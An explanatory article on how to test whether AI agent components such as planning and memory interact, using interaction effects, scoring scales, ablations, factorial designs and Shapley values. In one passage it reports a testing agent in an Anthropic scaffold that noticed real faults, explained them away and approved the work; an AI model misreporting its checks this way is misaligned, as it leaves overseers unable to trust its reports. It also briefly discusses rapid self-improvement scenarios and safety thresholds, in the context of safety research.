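# Measuring whether AI capabilities compound or add up independently

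## What does it mean for AI capabilities to compound rather than add up?

The capabilities of an AI system add up independently if improving two of them together raises performance by exactly the sum of the gains from improving each alone. They compound if the joint gain is larger than that sum. "Compounding" also has a looser meaning, borrowed from interest on savings, in which a gain in one ability leads to further gains later. Testing for each kind of compounding requires different evidence, and a system can compound in one sense but not the other.

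The question comes up mostly for AI agents. An agent is a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text) that acts in steps. The model writes a request, for example to open a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next request. The software and instructions around the model form the *scaffold*, which many authors call a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the system that enables a model to act as an agent, and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and model together.

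### Four abilities in one bug fix

In a survey of reasoning in agents, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) list planning and tool use among a single agent's core capabilities, and memory and feedback among the ways it improves. Fixing a software bug uses all four. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a deliberately small coding agent, and ten maintenance tasks for it in the code of a small online shop. In one task, the catalogue makes an off-by-one error when dividing products into pages. The task description is written like a bug report and does not name the faulty file.

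The model has to plan by breaking the job into smaller ones: finding the code that handles pages, working out which number is wrong, changing it and checking the result. It also needs tools, because a language model only produces text. Ark offers commands to list files, read a file, search for a string, run the project's tests and hand in a patch (a list of changed lines). The model needs memory because it retains nothing from one request to the next, so at each step Ark resends a summary of the files read and searches made so far, along with a record of the last four steps. If the tests fail after a change, the agent has to correct itself by working out what went wrong and revising the change.

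Ark, running on the model GPT-5.4 mini, fixed the pagination error with six tool calls in 18 seconds. It failed on another bug, in which the shop accepted orders that lacked a customer or products. Ark's patch passed every test the agent could see but failed hidden tests, because a customer record without an identifier still triggered the wrong kind of error. Valente ran each task only once, so this case can only illustrate how abilities depend on each other. Self-correction relies on the feedback that tools return, and here the tools reported no failures. Similarly, a plan helps only while it stays in the agent's memory.

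### The two-by-two table

Suppose a team tests one agent on one set of bugs under four conditions, with these (invented) success rates:

| | Without planning | With planning |
|---|---|---|
| **Without memory** | 20% | 35% |
| **With memory** | 30% | 60% |

Memory alone raises success by 10 percentage points and planning alone by 15. If the gains were additive, the agent with both would reach 20 + 10 + 15 = 45%. It reaches 60%, which is 15 points more. Statisticians call this difference the interaction effect. Let Y stand for the success rate, with the first subscript for memory and the second for planning (1 for on, 0 for off). Then the interaction is

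Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀ = 60 − 30 − 35 + 20 = +15 points.

Comparing each capability's gain with and without the other gives the same number. Planning adds 15 points for an agent without memory and 30 points for an agent with it, a difference of 15. Memory adds 10 points without planning and 25 with it, also a difference of 15. The interaction belongs to the pair, and these four numbers give no way to divide it between memory and planning.

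The formula is standard in epidemiology. In *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), VanderWeele and Knol apply it to lung cancer data, where the risk was 0.11% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The separate increases sum to 1.40 points and the increase with both is 4.39 points, so the interaction is about +3 points. A positive interaction is called *superadditive* and a negative one *subadditive*. If the agent with both memory and planning had reached only 40%, the interaction would have been −5 points and the gains subadditive, even though it would still have done better than with either one alone. The labels depend on the scale, here percentage points, and the same four numbers can get a different label on another scale.

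Economists describe the same relation in terms of complements and substitutes. *Complementarities and Systems* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994) defines two activities as *complements* if doing more of one increases the returns to doing more of the other. *Substitutes* lower each other's returns. For two components that are either on or off, being complements is the same as having superadditive gains. With three or more components, the joint gain is at least the sum of the separate gains if every pair are complements. But the total can also be superadditive when one pair are substitutes, if another pair are strong complements. In bug fixing, planning and memory are plausibly complements, because the agent has to remember a plan until it carries it out. Planning and self-correction could well be substitutes, since a careful plan prevents some of the mistakes that a later check would have caught.

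Milgrom and Roberts also describe changes that are useless or harmful individually but helpful together. They use this to explain why importing single elements of Japanese business practice into other countries often failed, while some attempts to adopt many elements at once succeeded. Similarly, telling an AI agent to re-check its work might do nothing until the agent can also run tests.

### Components, abilities and scores

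An experimenter can fill in such a table most easily for things that can be switched on and off. In agents, these are the components of the scaffold, which are often small. In *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), the planning component is an instruction to split the task into sub-goals, and the reflection component is a prompt, added after each step, that asks the model to evaluate its own work. These components are distinct from the model's ability to plan or spot its own mistakes, and from the score that the model and scaffold together reach on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks.

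A scaffold can include a component for an ability that is still weak. In early 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a scaffold for building whole applications, in which a separate agent tested the product. In early runs this agent noticed real faults, explained them away and approved the work. A model can also have an ability without the component for it. The same scaffold made Claude Opus 4.5 work in "sprints" of one feature at a time. The engineer removed the sprints for its successor, Opus 4.6, which worked coherently for over two hours without them. Someone who measured the sprint component on Opus 4.6 might find that it adds little, but it would be wrong to conclude the same about breaking work into pieces, because the model was by then doing this itself. This evidence is informal, since it rests on one engineer's reading of a few long runs. But the engineer is right that each component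 reflects an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that the assumption can go out of date.

Abilities can also move from the scaffold into the model. Liu and colleagues distinguish methods that organise a model's steps while it runs, without changing its parameters, from methods that train the behaviour into the parameters. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tried both kinds of method for planning on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Asking two models to write a plan before starting raised success by about 2 points. They also had a stronger model write the plan, keeping the original model and scaffold fixed, and report that the gains from better plans exceeded the losses they had seen when models moved to an unfamiliar scaffold. Both setups included a planning step, but the quality of the plans differed. Finally, they trained a model on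 plans and solutions from 576 solved tasks, all collected in one scaffold, and its scores rose in other scaffolds too.

The same paper reports cases where a score is a poor guide to ability. One model solved 49.7% of the benchmark in OpenHands, the scaffold it was trained in, but 20.4% in a minimal scaffold of about 100 lines. Another solved 52.6% in OpenHands and 8.4% in a scaffold named OpenCode. Its ability to fix bugs was the same in both, and its score fell mostly because OpenCode could not parse the format of the model's tool requests.

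Other papers report similar results. According to *Doc2Harness* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold shifted scores on their coding benchmark by 27.4 points, compared with 29.4 points for the choice of model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which a new scaffold raised the same model's score from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. *How good is your harness?* statistically separates the effects of scaffold and model on that benchmark and finds that picking the best scaffold improves scores about as much as picking the best model.

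Model and scaffold can also interact. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four scaffolds with each of several models in *When Agents Fail* and found that the ranking of the scaffolds changed with the model. They also extended the two-by-two subtraction to a larger grid. For each pairing, they took the share of runs that ended normally with a gradable result, subtracted the average for that model and the average for that scaffold, and added back the overall average. The remainder is how much better or worse the pairing did than the separate effects of the model and scaffold would predict, and its sign changed from benchmark to benchmark.

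Finding that two components interact in one scaffold with one model therefore shows only that those components interact. To show that the underlying abilities interact too, a researcher would have to vary the abilities themselves, for instance by training a model to plan better while leaving the scaffold unchanged.

### Static complementarity and capability cascades

The +15 points in the two-by-two table are an example of *static complementarity*, which means that at a single point in time, two abilities together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. A *capability cascade* is a series of improvements over time, in which a gain in one ability makes later gains in others larger or faster.

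The closest established model of a cascade comes from the economics of childhood. Cunha and Heckman (2007), in *The Technology of Skill Formation*, write a child's skills in the next period as

θₜ₊₁ = fₜ(h, θₜ, Iₜ),

where θₜ stands for present skills, Iₜ for present investment in the child and h for characteristics of the parents. Their model has two engines. *Self-productivity* means that more skill now produces more skill later, also across different skills: a child who feels secure explores more and so learns more. *Dynamic complementarity* means that more skill now makes the next investment more productive (in symbols, ∂²fₜ/∂θₜ∂Iₜ > 0). For AI, one could read θ as the abilities of present models and I as the computing power and research effort that go into the next ones, though nobody has shown that AI development follows an equation of this form.

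If better coding ability lets a laboratory finish its next improvement to memory in four months instead of six, there is a cascade from coding to memory, even if the two are exactly additive on every benchmark. Conversely, the agent in the table could gain 15 points from the combination of memory and planning and then stay at 60% indefinitely if nobody improved it further.

Static complementarity can lead developers to make a cascade of improvements. Planning adds 15 points for the agent without memory and 30 for the agent with it, so a developer who has just added memory has twice as much to gain from working on planning. Milgrom and Roberts describe the general mechanism. Increasing one complement raises the returns to the others, and when those increase in response, the returns to the first rise again.

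A cascade need not grow without limit. Cunha and Heckman assume diminishing returns to investment within each period, and in their model an early investment needs later ones to stay effective. They cite a study of Head Start, the American preschool programme, in which the performance of minority children declined after they left the programme and returned to disadvantaged surroundings. A table of four scores from a single date cannot show a cascade of any size. Detecting one requires a record over time and some way of telling whether a gain in one ability sped up the next or whether both came from more money and computing power.

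### Forecasts and safety thresholds

A forecaster who knew only the separate results for memory and planning would predict 45% for the combination, which is 15 points too low. If the two were substitutes, the same method would predict too much. Overlooking a cascade is the more serious error, because a cascade affects the rate of progress and the forecast gets further off each year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the scenario that worries people most, in which AI that can automate much of AI research might start a feedback loop that compresses years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside laboratories where outsiders see little of it.

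Safety thresholds have a similar weakness. A threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer should take extra precautions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) objects that thresholds for individual capabilities do not usually cover combinations, such as capability A at one level with capability B at another. A model could stay under both limits and still be dangerous if A and B are strong complements. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes tracking "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that a dangerous action requires. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) sets a threshold for something closer to a cascade, in which AI agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly (within a year, say), using less than 100 times the training compute of leading developers and help from at most a handful of people with generic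 technical skills. The paper acknowledges that AI may never reach this threshold if software alone cannot produce rapid improvement with few resources.

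## Does the answer depend on how performance is scored?

Whether two abilities together yield more than the sum of their separate gains depends on the scale used to score performance. Suppose an agent solves 10% of a benchmark with neither of two components, 20% with only component A, 20% with only component B, and 40% with both. These figures are invented, as are the others in this section that have no source. In percentage points, the interaction is 40 − 20 − 20 + 10 = +10, so the gains are superadditive.

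In relative terms, A doubles the success rate both without B, from 10% to 20%, and with B, from 20% to 40%. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the interaction on the logarithmic scale is ln 40 − ln 20 − ln 20 + ln 10 = 0. We would expect this if fixing a bug had two stages, finding the fault and repairing it, and A doubled the chance of completing the first while B doubled the chance of completing the second.

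A third scale is the *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. A 10% success rate means odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of −2.20. The log-odds are −1.39 at 20% and −0.41 at 40%, so the interaction is −0.41 + 1.39 + 1.39 − 2.20 = +0.17, which is slightly superadditive.

A stronger agent might solve 50% of tasks with neither component, 80% with either one alone and 94% with both. In percentage points, the interaction is 94 − 80 − 80 + 50 = −16, so the components look like substitutes. In log-odds, the four values are 0, 1.39, 1.39 and 2.75, and the interaction is about zero.

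In real data, an interaction can also change sign depending on the scale. In the lung cancer figures for smoking and asbestos, the interaction is about +3 percentage points. But asbestos alone multiplied the risk by about 6 and smoking alone by about 9. Multiplying these effects together would give a joint risk of 5.8%. The actual joint risk was 4.5%, so the interaction is negative on the logarithmic scale.

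### A baseline from toxicology

Pharmacologists have the same difficulty when they ask whether two drugs do more together than apart. Bliss (1939), in *The toxicity of poisons applied jointly*, described one type of joint action in which the ingredients act independently and in different ways, for example on different vital systems. An organism then survives the mixture only if it survives both poisons, so the surviving fractions multiply. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* gives the rule in terms of the fractions affected:

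f₁₂ = f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂.

The last term removes the double count of organisms that either poison would have killed.

When the formula is applied to an agent, solving a task takes the place of dying. The formula assumes that nothing happens without a drug, but the first agent above solves 10% of tasks with neither component. Entering its 20% success rate with each component alone gives 36%, which counts those tasks twice. Using failure rates avoids this. Components A and B each cut failures from 90% to 80%, leaving 8/9 of them. If they act independently, the failure rate with both is 90% × 8/9 × 8/9 = 71.1%, so the agent should succeed on 28.9% of tasks. It actually succeeds on 40%, about 11 points more than expected under independence.

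The table compares the scales for both examples and for the agent with memory and planning from the earlier two-by-two table.

| Scale or baseline | 10, 20, 20, 40% | 50, 80, 80, 94% | 20, 30, 35, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +10 | −16 | +15 |
| Logarithm of success rate | 0 | −0.31 | +0.13 |
| Log-odds | +0.17 | −0.02 | +0.49 |
| Points above Bliss's prediction | +11 | +2 | +17 |

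Bliss's rule suits components that offer separate routes to the same goal, such as two different tools for locating a bug, but it is a poor baseline for components that do nearly the same thing. *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy* points out that the rule fails the "sham combination" test, which requires that a drug not appear to interact with itself. The same paper describes a much looser baseline, the effect of the better single drug. Every agent in the table would pass this baseline, including the one whose combined gain falls 16 points short of the sum of its separate gains.

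### Removable and crossover interactions

Psychologists encountered this problem in research on memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and the recall rate drops further in one condition than in the other (an interaction between delay and condition). The larger drop does not by itself show that people forget faster in that condition, because the recall rate is only an indirect measure of the quality of the stored information. Loftus drew four possible curves linking the two, all of which make recall more likely when the information is better. When the curves are used to convert recall rates into information quality, two preserve the interaction, one eliminates it and one reverses it.

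Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction *removable* if some order-preserving change of scale makes it vanish. In a two-by-two table, an interaction is removable whenever each component helps both with and without the other. In the first example, scoring 10% as 0, 20% as 1 and 40% as 2 preserves the order, and each component then adds 1 while the two together add 2. The same scores work for 50%, 80% and 94%. Even the agent with memory and planning, whose interaction is positive in every row of the table, becomes additive with scores of 0, 1, 1.5 and 2.5. An order-preserving change of scale can also turn an additive result into an interaction.

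A *crossover interaction* remains under any order-preserving change of scale. Suppose that a prompt to re-check work raises an agent's success rate from 20% to 30% when the agent cannot run tests, but lowers it from 60% to 50% when it can. On every such scale, 30% stays above 20% and 50% stays below 60%, so the prompt helps in one setting and hurts in the other. The ability to run tests helps with or without the prompt, so someone who looked only at its effect would miss the crossover. The business practices that Milgrom and Roberts describe as harmful alone but helpful together also form a crossover.

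An intermediate case, which Wagenmakers and colleagues call "borderline nonremovable", occurs when a component has no effect in one setting and a clear effect in the other. In theory, no change of scale can remove this interaction, but establishing that requires showing that an effect is exactly zero, which a non-significant test result cannot do.

Crossovers seem to be rare, at least in psychology. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classed only four as nonremovable. They also gave 100 students and academics a questionnaire with an example of each type, and only four people identified the removable interaction as removable.

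Experiments with three strengths of each ability can sometimes rule out additivity even without a crossover. The numbers below come from an invented example by Loftus, with labels changed to fit an agent:

| | Weak planning | Medium planning | Strong planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak memory** | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| **Medium memory** | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| **Strong memory** | 50% | 70% | 90% |

In this table, improving either memory or planning raises the score at every level of the other. Suppose some order-preserving scale made each cell the sum of a memory value (m₁, m₂ or m₃) and a planning value (p₁, p₂ or p₃). Because 70% is more than 65%, m₃ + p₂ > m₂ + p₃. Because 45% is more than 35%, m₂ + p₁ > m₁ + p₂. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling m₂ and p₂ gives m₃ + p₁ > m₁ + p₃, so strong memory with weak planning should score higher than weak memory with strong planning. It scores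 lower (50% against 55%), so no order-preserving scale makes this table additive. Measurement theorists call this test *double cancellation*. The table would have passed if the 55% had been 40%.

### Floors and ceilings

The agent that starts by solving 50% of tasks could not have additive gains in percentage points. Each component alone adds 30 points, so additive gains would require a score of 110%. Even if the agent solved every task with both components, the interaction would be −10 points because scores cannot exceed 100%.

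A floor has the opposite effect. Suppose that A and B each add exactly 2 to the log-odds of success on any task, whatever else the agent has. The interaction in percentage points then depends on how hard the benchmark is:

| Tasks | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 11.9% | about +9 points |
| Medium | 11.9% | 50% | 50% | 88.1% | 0 |
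| Easy | 88.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 99.8% | about −9 points |

A team would report that the same components compound if it tested them only on hard tasks, but overlap if it tested them only on easy ones.

Switching to log-odds solves this problem only partly. An agent with a true success rate of 0.2% will usually solve none of 100 tasks, and the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity. Other floors and ceilings come from the benchmark. Guessing earns about 25% on questions with four options, and if some tasks have faulty tests, no agent can reach 100%. Loftus explicitly assumed that no underlying rate was exactly 0 or 1. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that small differences are very hard to detect near either extreme, so a component may seem useless alone and valuable in combination only because the tasks were too hard. They suggest *matching*, which in their field means adjusting study time so that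 young and old people start from the same recall rate. For agents, a researcher could choose tasks on which the versions with and without memory do equally well, then add planning to both.

### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

The best-known argument about scoring scales in AI concerns model size. A sudden jump in a score means that one increase in size adds far more than the increase before it, and whether a jump appears can depend on how performance is scored. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when performance rose sharply.

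Wei and colleagues had already noted that giving a model credit only for a fully correct answer can hide steady improvement on parts of the answer. They checked six tasks and found that small models were assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. They thought this was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no partly correct answers.

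Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), offered the flaw as a general explanation for apparently emergent abilities. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises in equal steps from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score for complete answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so the second step adds about three times as much as the first.

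"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on two arithmetic tasks. Counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers replaced sudden jumps in performance with smooth improvement as the models got larger. A larger test set also showed that the small models' accuracy was above chance, which earlier tests had been too small to detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer, the paper's lead author, told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts. The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that most of the jumps reported by then could have come from the scoring.

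Some replies disputed whether the smoother measures were the right ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000, so giving credit for each correct digit may reward answers that merely look right. The paper also lists tasks, including French-to-English translation, on which scores still jumped even with partial credit.

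In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps under continuous measures. They compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models of three sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The researchers found the same turning point when they scored the probability a model gave to the correct option.

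Schaeffer's later work found that continuous scoring does not make progress predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), written with Schoelkopf and others, tracked individual questions through each step of the scoring. On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. When the scoring counted only the probabilities of the available options, that share fell to 40%, because the probabilities of the wrong options also changed as models grew. The Brier score, a continuous measure that the 2023 paper had used to smooth out jumps, did not restore the correlation.

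Chance in training accounts for some of the jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each of many sizes, varying only their random starting values and the order of their data. Near the size where a jump appeared, the models fell into two groups, those that could add numbers longer than any in their training data and those that could not. The share of successful models mostly grew gradually with size, so someone who trained one model per size could see either a jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck. The two groups remained when the researchers switched to a continuous measure.

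The same split appeared on MMLU in 80 partly reset copies of a small language model. Many copies in the lower group could not answer in multiple-choice format, so they scored near zero regardless of their subject knowledge. Under this scoring rule, subject knowledge and the ability to answer in the required format are strong complements, so part of the jump on such a test can come from the formatting ability.

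The most direct evidence of a real jump comes from inside very small models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed models of 14 to 410 million parameters through training. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, the probability of the correct next word or symbol stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. At the same point, the model learned attention patterns, which determine which earlier parts of a text it draws on. The task needs two of these patterns, one that picks out the preceding item and one that copies. When the researchers inserted the later version's patterns into the earlier version, they recovered most of the improvement. This comes close to demonstrating that two parts of a model complement each other, though for a simple skill and in models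 a tiny fraction of the size of current systems.

Sun and Wang (2025), as described by Berti and colleagues, analyzed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that averaging over so many models could easily hide jumps in individual ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

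All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps reported in 2022 but not all of those found since. Even a real jump with model size is weak evidence of compounding, because a larger model is usually better at many things at once. To attribute the jump to a combination of abilities, a researcher has to find the parts and vary them separately, as Baherwani and colleagues did with attention patterns.

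### Choosing a scale

Percentage points are the right scale for practical consequences. A company that pays for bug fixes wants to know how many more bugs an agent will fix with both components, and 10 extra fixes per 100 bugs are worth the same whatever curve links success to ability. Wagenmakers and colleagues don't object to reading interactions this way, but they do object when researchers go on to draw conclusions about the underlying process. The practical reading holds only for tasks of similar difficulty, because the same components can have an interaction of +9 points on hard tasks and −9 on easy ones.

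For claims about underlying ability, log-odds are usually the better choice. They have no ceiling at 100%, and going from 90% to 99% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 92%. This fits the intuition that removing nine-tenths of the remaining failures is a large improvement. Log-odds also match the Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing exams, which assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. But this is an assumption about how ability works. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that an additive pattern in log-odds does not make an interaction on another plausible scale any less valid, and they recommend trying several scales. An interaction that keeps its sign on all of them, like that of memory and planning in the earlier table, deserves more confidence than one that does not.

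When performance is measured by the length of task an agent can complete, the logarithm of length is the natural scale, because tasks range from seconds to days and improvements tend to come as multiples. Suppose an agent can handle one-hour tasks without either of two components, two-hour tasks with either one and four-hour tasks with both. In hours, the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = +1. On the logarithmic scale it is zero, because each component doubles the length with or without the other. The extra hour matters to someone deciding whether the agent can take over a half-day job, but the logarithm is better for testing whether the components strengthen each other, because independent doublings always look like compounding when measured in hours.

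Researchers can name the scale before they run the experiment, to guard against choosing the one that favors their result. If they also publish the results for all four conditions, readers can recompute the interaction on any other scale.

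## Which experiments can detect interactions between abilities?

Researchers usually test the parts of an agent by *ablation*, which means removing one component, rerunning the same tasks and recording how far the score falls. The drop measures what that component contributes to the finished system, but it doesn't show whether the components strengthen each other, because removing a useful component usually lowers the score whether or not it strengthens the others.

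### Removing one component at a time

The table below compares three invented agents. The first is the agent with memory and planning from the earlier two-by-two table, and the others differ from it only in their score with both components.

| | Neither | Memory only | Planning only | Both | Drop without memory | Drop without planning | Sum of drops | Gain of both over neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
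| Complements | 20% | 30% | 35% | 60% | 25 | 30 | 55 | 40 |
| Additive | 20% | 30% | 35% | 45% | 10 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Substitutes | 20% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

Every removal hurts all three agents, including the one whose components are substitutes.

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to recover from failures, then ran an ablation on the four parts of the training. Three parts were sets of examples that taught the model to repair its own mistakes midway through a task, to restart a task with a better approach, and to act on a user's correction. The fourth, distillation, trained the model to favor the words it would have favored after reading advice about similar failures. Removing any of the four lowered scores on both halves of AgentNoiseBench, a benchmark with faulty tools and difficult users. The paper concludes that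 the parts are "complementary". That is fair if the word only means that each part adds something, but the ablation doesn't show that the parts interact, because additive parts would have produced the same pattern.

Ablations become more informative when researchers also test the bare system, with every component removed. Under additivity, the separate drops sum to the full system's gain over the bare one. A larger sum points to complements and a smaller one to substitutes. For two components, this "sum test" gives exactly the interaction effect:

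(Y₁₁ − Y₀₁) + (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀) − (Y₁₁ − Y₀₀) = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀.

For the first agent in the table, the result is 55 − 40 = +15 points, as before.

Dong and colleagues report scores for the untrained Qwen3-8B too, so readers can run the test on their results:

| Part removed | Drop on τ² tasks | Drop on Vita tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing own mistakes | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Restarting the task | 3.5 | 2.1 |
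| Acting on user corrections | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Distillation | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| **Sum of drops** | **13.2** | **9.7** |
| **Gain over untrained model** | **25.7** | **7.9** |

The two halves of the benchmark suggest opposite conclusions. On the τ² tasks, the drops account for only about half of the gain, which looks like substitution. But the remaining 12.5 points could come entirely from the ordinary successful examples and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that were also part of the training, since the researchers never removed either.

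On the Vita tasks, the drops sum to 1.8 points more than the gain. The two untested parts can't explain this excess if removing them would also have lowered the score, because their drops would increase it. Noise could easily explain it. The full system's score enters the calculation three times, so if each score had an independent standard error of 1 point, the excess would have a standard error of about 3.7 points. The sign of the difference also depends on the scale, since in log-odds the Vita drops sum to 1.00, less than the gain of 1.11. The ablation therefore leaves open whether the parts of Agent-Reflex are complements.

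Ablation can also miss components that matter. Suppose an agent solves 20% of tasks with neither of two search tools and 50% with either one or both. Removing one tool doesn't lower the score, so a developer who looked only at single removals might delete both and lose 30 points. The sum test would reveal the problem, because the individual drops add up to 0 while the two tools together add 30 points. In *PublicAgent* (2025), which tests a team of agents that analyze public data, a coordinating agent takes over the work of whichever specialist is missing. The drops therefore measure how much better each specialist is than the coordinator.

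*The Little Scientist* (2026) includes all the conditions that the sum test needs. Its full scaffold makes an agent work like a scientist. Four versions each remove one element, such as written predictions or a record of suspected causes, and another removes the whole scientific layer. The last version adds back only note-filing, to test whether keeping records is enough without the scientific method.

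With three or more components, the sum test measures only the net interaction. The effects of one pair of complements and one pair of substitutes can cancel out, so equal totals do not prove that the components are additive.

### Testing every combination

A *full factorial experiment* runs every on/off combination of the chosen components, so *k* components need 2ᵏ conditions. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tests all eight combinations of three aids for translating mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs: a specialised translation model, feedback from the checker, and search. In the condition with no aids, the model makes a single attempt. *More Is Not Always Better* tests all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning (instructions to set out evidence and next steps) and reflection.

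Researchers often summarise the results with a regression. Let sᵢ be 1 if component *i* is on and 0 if it is off. The model

Y = c + Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

has a coefficient wᵢ for each component and a coefficient Jᵢⱼ for each pair. With only two components, J is the interaction from the two-by-two table. With more, and no terms for larger groups, J is an average over the settings of the other components. In *More Is Not Always Better*, the coefficient for structured reasoning and reflection is +0.031 on a score from 0 to 1 that measures how well the words of an answer match the correct one. It averages eight two-by-two tables, whose interactions range from −0.048 when the agent has no other component to +0.151 when it also has tools and planning.

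The meaning of the coefficients in such a regression depends on how the components are coded. If off and on are coded as 0 and 1, wᵢ is the effect of component i when all the others are off. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) recommends −0.5 and +0.5 instead, which makes wᵢ the component's average effect and leaves J unchanged. Another common choice, −1 and +1, makes J a quarter of its value under the other two codings.

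A smaller experiment can run a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes input files for physics simulators and has four optional components: document search, a final check, a validator that the agent can call and a memory sheet. They chose a factorial design because adding or removing components one at a time can miss two that help only together. They ran 8 of the 16 combinations, those with none, two or all four components on.

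This fraction separates each component's average effect from the interactions between pairs, but it does not separate those interactions from one another. The interaction between R and S is mixed with the one between X and M, and the other four pairs overlap in the same way. No condition has exactly one component on, so the eight conditions cannot fill even one two-by-two table. A team can use this design to decide which components are worth keeping, but it needs more conditions to find out which pairs are complements.

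### Harsanyi dividends and Shapley values

Once every combination has a score, the *Harsanyi dividend* measures what a group of components adds beyond the contributions of all its smaller subgroups. The term comes from game theory. If v(T) is the score with the components in T switched on, the dividend of a group S is

d(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T).

The dividend of a single component is its gain when added to the bare agent. For a pair, it is the usual interaction effect. For three, it is how much the interaction of two components changes when the third is present. *More Is Not Always Better* reports an interaction between structured reasoning and reflection of +0.126 when the agent has tools and −0.048 when it does not, with the other components off in both cases. The dividend of all three is the difference, +0.175 when calculated from unrounded values, and an experiment that tested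 only pairs could not have detected it.

The *Shapley value* answers a different question, namely how to divide the total gain among the components. Imagine adding the components one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the score changes each time component *i* arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes:

φᵢ = Σ_{S⊆N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

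where N is the set of all *n* components. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the components in S come before *i*. The values always add up to the full system's gain over the bare one.

For the agent with memory and planning, memory adds 10 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 17.5. Planning adds 15 or 30, so its value is 22.5. These values add up to the 40-point gain. But another agent could score 20% with neither component, 37.5% with memory, 42.5% with planning and 60% with both. Its gains are exactly additive, yet its Shapley values are also 17.5 and 22.5, so these values alone cannot distinguish the two agents.

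Shapley values can hide interactions because they divide each dividend equally among the members of the group. The 15 points from combining memory and planning become 7.5 for each, with no sign that they came from the combination. Positive and negative interactions can also cancel. In *More Is Not Always Better*, structured reasoning lowers the score by 0.068 when added to tools alone and raises it by 0.094 when added to tools, planning and reflection, but its Shapley value is only +0.028.

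Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Who's the MVP* that Shapley values capture both the direct contributions of an agent's modules and the interactions between them. The interactions do affect the Shapley values, but readers cannot recover them from those values alone. They tested all 16 combinations of four modules, so readers could also use the scores to calculate the dividends, which separate the interactions from the direct contributions.

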